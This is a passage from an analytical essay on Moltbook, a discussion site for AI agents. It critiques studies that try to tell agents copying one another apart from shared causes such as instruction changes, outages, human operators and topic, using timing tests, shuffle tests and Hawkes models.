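An outage works the same way in reverse, by removing peers. It is a weaker test of copying because the remaining agents can still read the code that the offline agents wrote before the outage.

### When the event hits everyone

Real events are rarely as tidy as experiments. Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, changed its instructions several times in its first weeks. Agents fetched these instructions from the site and followed them step by step. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) recovered 41 archived copies of the instruction files, identified six changes, and compared the site's activity before and after each one.

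Some of the shifts were large. On 8 February 2026, new rules capped what agents could do in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, the instructions began telling agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Someone who had the posts but not the files might have thought that the agents were posting less because they were imitating one another.

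Most of these changes applied to every agent that fetched the files, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Several changes were also made at the same time. On 25 February, the site introduced a puzzle that agents had to solve before a post became visible, and it relaxed its advice on whom to follow. Posts rose by 160%, but the data can't show whether the puzzle, the relaxed advice or something outside the site was responsible.

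The cap on newcomers comes closest to the half-updated fleet because it exempted older agents. An analyst could check whether older agents commented less in forums that had relied on newcomers, but Zerhoudi and colleagues measured only the newcomers. Even if older agents did comment less, the drop would be hard to interpret, because they would have had fewer comments to answer. In the week before the cap, an outage also ended and agents went from checking the site every few hours to checking it every 30 minutes.

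### Who was really posting?

The outage began on 31 January, after security researchers found that anyone could open Moltbook's database. The site returned on 3 February with every agent's login token reset. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used this event to check a method for distinguishing agents that ran by themselves from agents that people were prompting.

Most Moltbook agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a schedule known as a heartbeat. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that a person's interventions would make the intervals irregular. The measure was

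coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

Only 9,838 of 55,932 accounts had the five posts the calculation required. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which counted as human influence.

These cut-offs are doubtful, because an agent can wake on schedule and find nothing worth posting. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The intervals between its posts then have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − p). This is 0.71 if the agent posts half the times it wakes, and 0.95 if it posts one time in ten. It falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes.

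Events on the site could push even a perfectly regular agent's score above 1.0. An agent with 29 four-hour intervals and one 48-hour interval caused by the outage would score above 1.4. Li removed intervals shorter than a second but apparently kept those that spanned the outage. An agent with 20 four-hour intervals followed by 100 half-hour ones, because the site changed its instructions, would score 1.2.

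Lewis (2026) objects more generally in *Autoreflection* that irregular posting doesn't establish a human author, even though regular posting can establish automation. An agent's activity can be irregular because it wakes when somebody mentions it, retries after hitting a limit, or stops when a laptop is switched off. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active long-lasting agents and found that 99 were irregular, yet one of those 99 had produced 58,995 posts and comments at a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to type. Their scores aren't directly comparable with Li's because they counted comments as well as posts.

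Li used the outage to show that the classification worked. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall (a figure that doesn't match the 54.8% above). Li's explanation was that people reconnected their own agents quickly, while unattended agents had to wait until somebody noticed. But the paper also reports an unusually high share of regular agents between 3 and 6 February, which it explains with the contradictory claim that heartbeat agents needed no reconnecting and resumed first.

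The 87.7% may also be partly built in. Accounts that posted soon after the restart had often posted before the outage too, so their records contained the long gap that makes an agent look irregular. Accounts that joined later had no such gap. Li had no list of posts that people were known to have prompted, which would have settled the matter. (The stated start and end of the outage are also about 68 hours apart, although the paper calls it a 44-hour shutdown.)

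Other evidence of human operators doesn't depend on the cut-offs. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments Li had collected by 5 February (131,399 of 405,707). Nearly all of those with a readable date were posted on one day. On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented, a median of 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four. Their comments were more varied than usual, which could mean several operators or a script with varied prompts. Either way, an analyst who looked only at timing would find one account following another within seconds on hundreds of posts, and might conclude that one was influencing the other.

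People can also make agents alike in less deliberate ways. Operators read the same news, see the same screenshots and suggest the same subjects to their agents. Li found that none of the first posts on six themes that had attracted media attention, including machine consciousness and a joke religion about crustaceans, came from a clearly regular account. This is weak evidence that people wrote them, given the problems with the cut-offs. The phrase "my human" is a clearer case of a shared condition because it was in the site's instructions. Before the outage, it appeared in 17.2% of posts and comments.

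In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. They infer that people triggered much of the posting. Agents on personal computers would show the same daily rhythm if they ran only while the computers were on. In both cases, the operators' working day makes unconnected agents active at the same time. Moltbook doesn't reveal the agents' system prompts (*Behind the Prompt*, 2026), so outsiders can't easily correct for this.

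Li's results concern who was posting and don't show whether one agent changed another. The closest measure of influence is reply length. In threads that irregular accounts started, the average fell from 119 words in the opening post to 16 two levels down, which Li describes as human influence fading. But replies are usually shorter than posts, whoever started the thread. An analyst would also find it hard to reuse the outage to measure influence, because it hit every agent, and the order in which agents came back depended on their operators, who may have resembled one another in other ways.

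### Tests that use only the order of events

Where no event separates the agents, analysts often fall back on timing, using tests such as these.

| Test | What the analyst does | What it can rule out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagged correlation | Relates an agent's behaviour to what its peers did earlier | Brief shocks that hit everyone at once | Conditions that last, and updates that arrive in waves |
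| Shuffled timestamps | Keeps the agents and links but mixes up the times | Fixed habits, and sorting on them | Shared causes that reach linked agents in a set order |
| Reversed ties | Checks whether readers also seem to affect the agents they read | Causes that affect both agents equally | Causes that affect one of the two earlier or more strongly |

Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian proposed the shuffle test in *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks*. Suppose there are 100 pairs in which one agent reads the other but not the reverse, and both eventually use a certain phrase. If they use it only because of fixed habits, either agent is equally likely to have used it first, so the agent that is read should be first in about 50 pairs. Thousands of random shuffles of the times of first use show how much this count varies by chance, here with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 80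 would be very unlikely without influence or some other cause that depends on who reads whom. When the researchers applied the test to the photo site Flickr, they found that people's tags resembled their contacts' tags but that influence couldn't account for the resemblance.

Agents' schedules can make the test unreliable. Suppose Moltbook adds the phrase to its instructions at nine o'clock, and every agent uses it at its next check-in. Agents mostly read the newest posts, so an agent that checks in at 9:10 tends to read one that checked in shortly before, say at 9:05. The agent being read will then use the phrase first in all 100 pairs, even though no agent copied another. If all the agents check in during the same minute, there is hardly any order to test. An operator who knows the schedule can compare the 9:10 agent with others that check in at 9:10 but read different peers.

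Reversing the ties, as Christakis and Fowler did with friendships, doesn't solve this problem. *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds* (2016) calls the test a strong safeguard against sorting but says it is of little use where ties run both ways. Few do on Moltbook, where Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3% of links between commenters ran in both directions. But the test would still mislead in the example of the 9:10 agent. The agent that is read always uses the phrase first, so the forward direction shows an apparent effect and the reverse doesn't. Shalizi and Thomas's simulation also produced such differences from sorting alone.

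A more elaborate approach is to test whether peers' past behaviour improves predictions. In *Detecting Social Influence in Event Cascades by Comparing Discriminative Rankers*, Soni, Ramirez and Eisenstein (2018) trained two models to predict who would act next. One used each person's past actions and position in the network, and the other also used their contacts' past actions. If the second model predicts better on new data, that counts as evidence of influence, provided that no hidden cause remains. For example, an agent that always wakes five minutes after its peer would pass this test even if the peer had no influence on it.

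Soni and colleagues compared their method with a popular alternative, the Hawkes process, in which every action temporarily raises the rate of further actions:

rate of agent i at time t = μᵢ + Σ αⱼᵢ e^(−ω(t − τ))

Here μ is agent i's usual rate, τ is the time of an earlier action by agent j, α is how much that action raises agent i's rate, and ω is how fast the effect fades. In some sets of simulations without influence, a test based on this model falsely detected influence in almost every run, because events were missing or the analyst had assumed the wrong ω. Both problems are likely on Moltbook. The dataset in *Behind the Prompt* contains 51.7% of the posts from the first 12 days, and Li's final sample has complete threads for only 11.6% of comments.

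### Does hostility spread in a thread?

Two studies of Moltbook seem to disagree about whether agents pick up one another's mood. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model label posts and comments as hostile if they were openly antagonistic towards another agent. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. The researchers describe conflict as contagious.

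In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) classified 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. Of the replies to negative content, 29.67% were negative and 53.36% were neutral. They conclude that agents mostly neutralise negativity.

The two sets of figures are compatible. Most comments under hostile posts weren't hostile either, and replies to negative content were negative more often than replies to neutral (17.37%) or positive content (11.34%). Influence requires only that negative replies be more common than they would have been otherwise, whereas Ben chaabane and colleagues asked whether they were in the majority. When the researchers shuffled the replies' labels, the share after negative content fell to 19.56%, leaving an excess of about 10 points to explain.

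A shared topic could explain all of it. Suppose a third of threads are about heated subjects, where 40% of posts and replies are negative, and the rest are about calm ones, where 10% are. Nobody responds to anyone's mood. Overall, 20% of replies are negative, but after a negative post the share is

(1/3 × 0.4² + 2/3 × 0.1²) / 0.2 = 30%

Shuffling the labels would bring it back to 20%, almost exactly as in the real data. The shuffle breaks the link between a reply and its topic as well as the link to its parent.

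Toxicity on Moltbook varies widely by topic. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 35.61% of political posts and comments as toxic, compared with 0.50% of those about technology. Neither study of mood compared threads on the same topic. Topic may not explain everything, though, because comments often strayed from the topic of the original post. Only 22.9% of the comments labelled political were replies to political posts.

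Daily sentiment averages don't settle whether agents imitate each other or respond to shared causes. Ben chaabane and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5499 between the average sentiment of posts and of comments on the same day, and 0.5397 between posts and the next day's comments. They take this as a sign that little sentiment spreads from day to day. But Zerhoudi and colleagues report that half of the posts that got any comment got the first one within 55 seconds, so influence through replies would mostly show up on the same day. A subject that agents discuss for several days could also produce both correlations. If comments reflect only the current day's subjects, and the average sentiment of posts has a correlation of 0.98 from one day to the next, the next-day correlation between posts and comments will be 0.55 × 0.98, or 0.54.

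A few persistent accounts may also produce some of what looks like imitation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 39.5% of the threads with comments, one agent other than the original poster had written more than half of the comments. If a hostile agent writes the first comment and then five more, the thread becomes more hostile even if no other agent does. When Ben chaabane and colleagues removed the most active tenth of agents, the share of negative replies to negative content fell from 29.67% to 23.46%.

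An analyst could hold the topic fixed by comparing comments on the same post from the minute before its first hostile comment and the minute after. If other agents' hostility rose from 4% to 9%, the post's subject couldn't be the reason. The comparison would miss some influence, because an agent may load a thread before the hostile comment appears and reply afterwards. The peer's message similarly came too late in the pilot for *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*. The analyst could also mistake an organised attack for contagion, since one operator's accounts may all arrive within the same minute, like the four that commented 12 seconds apart.
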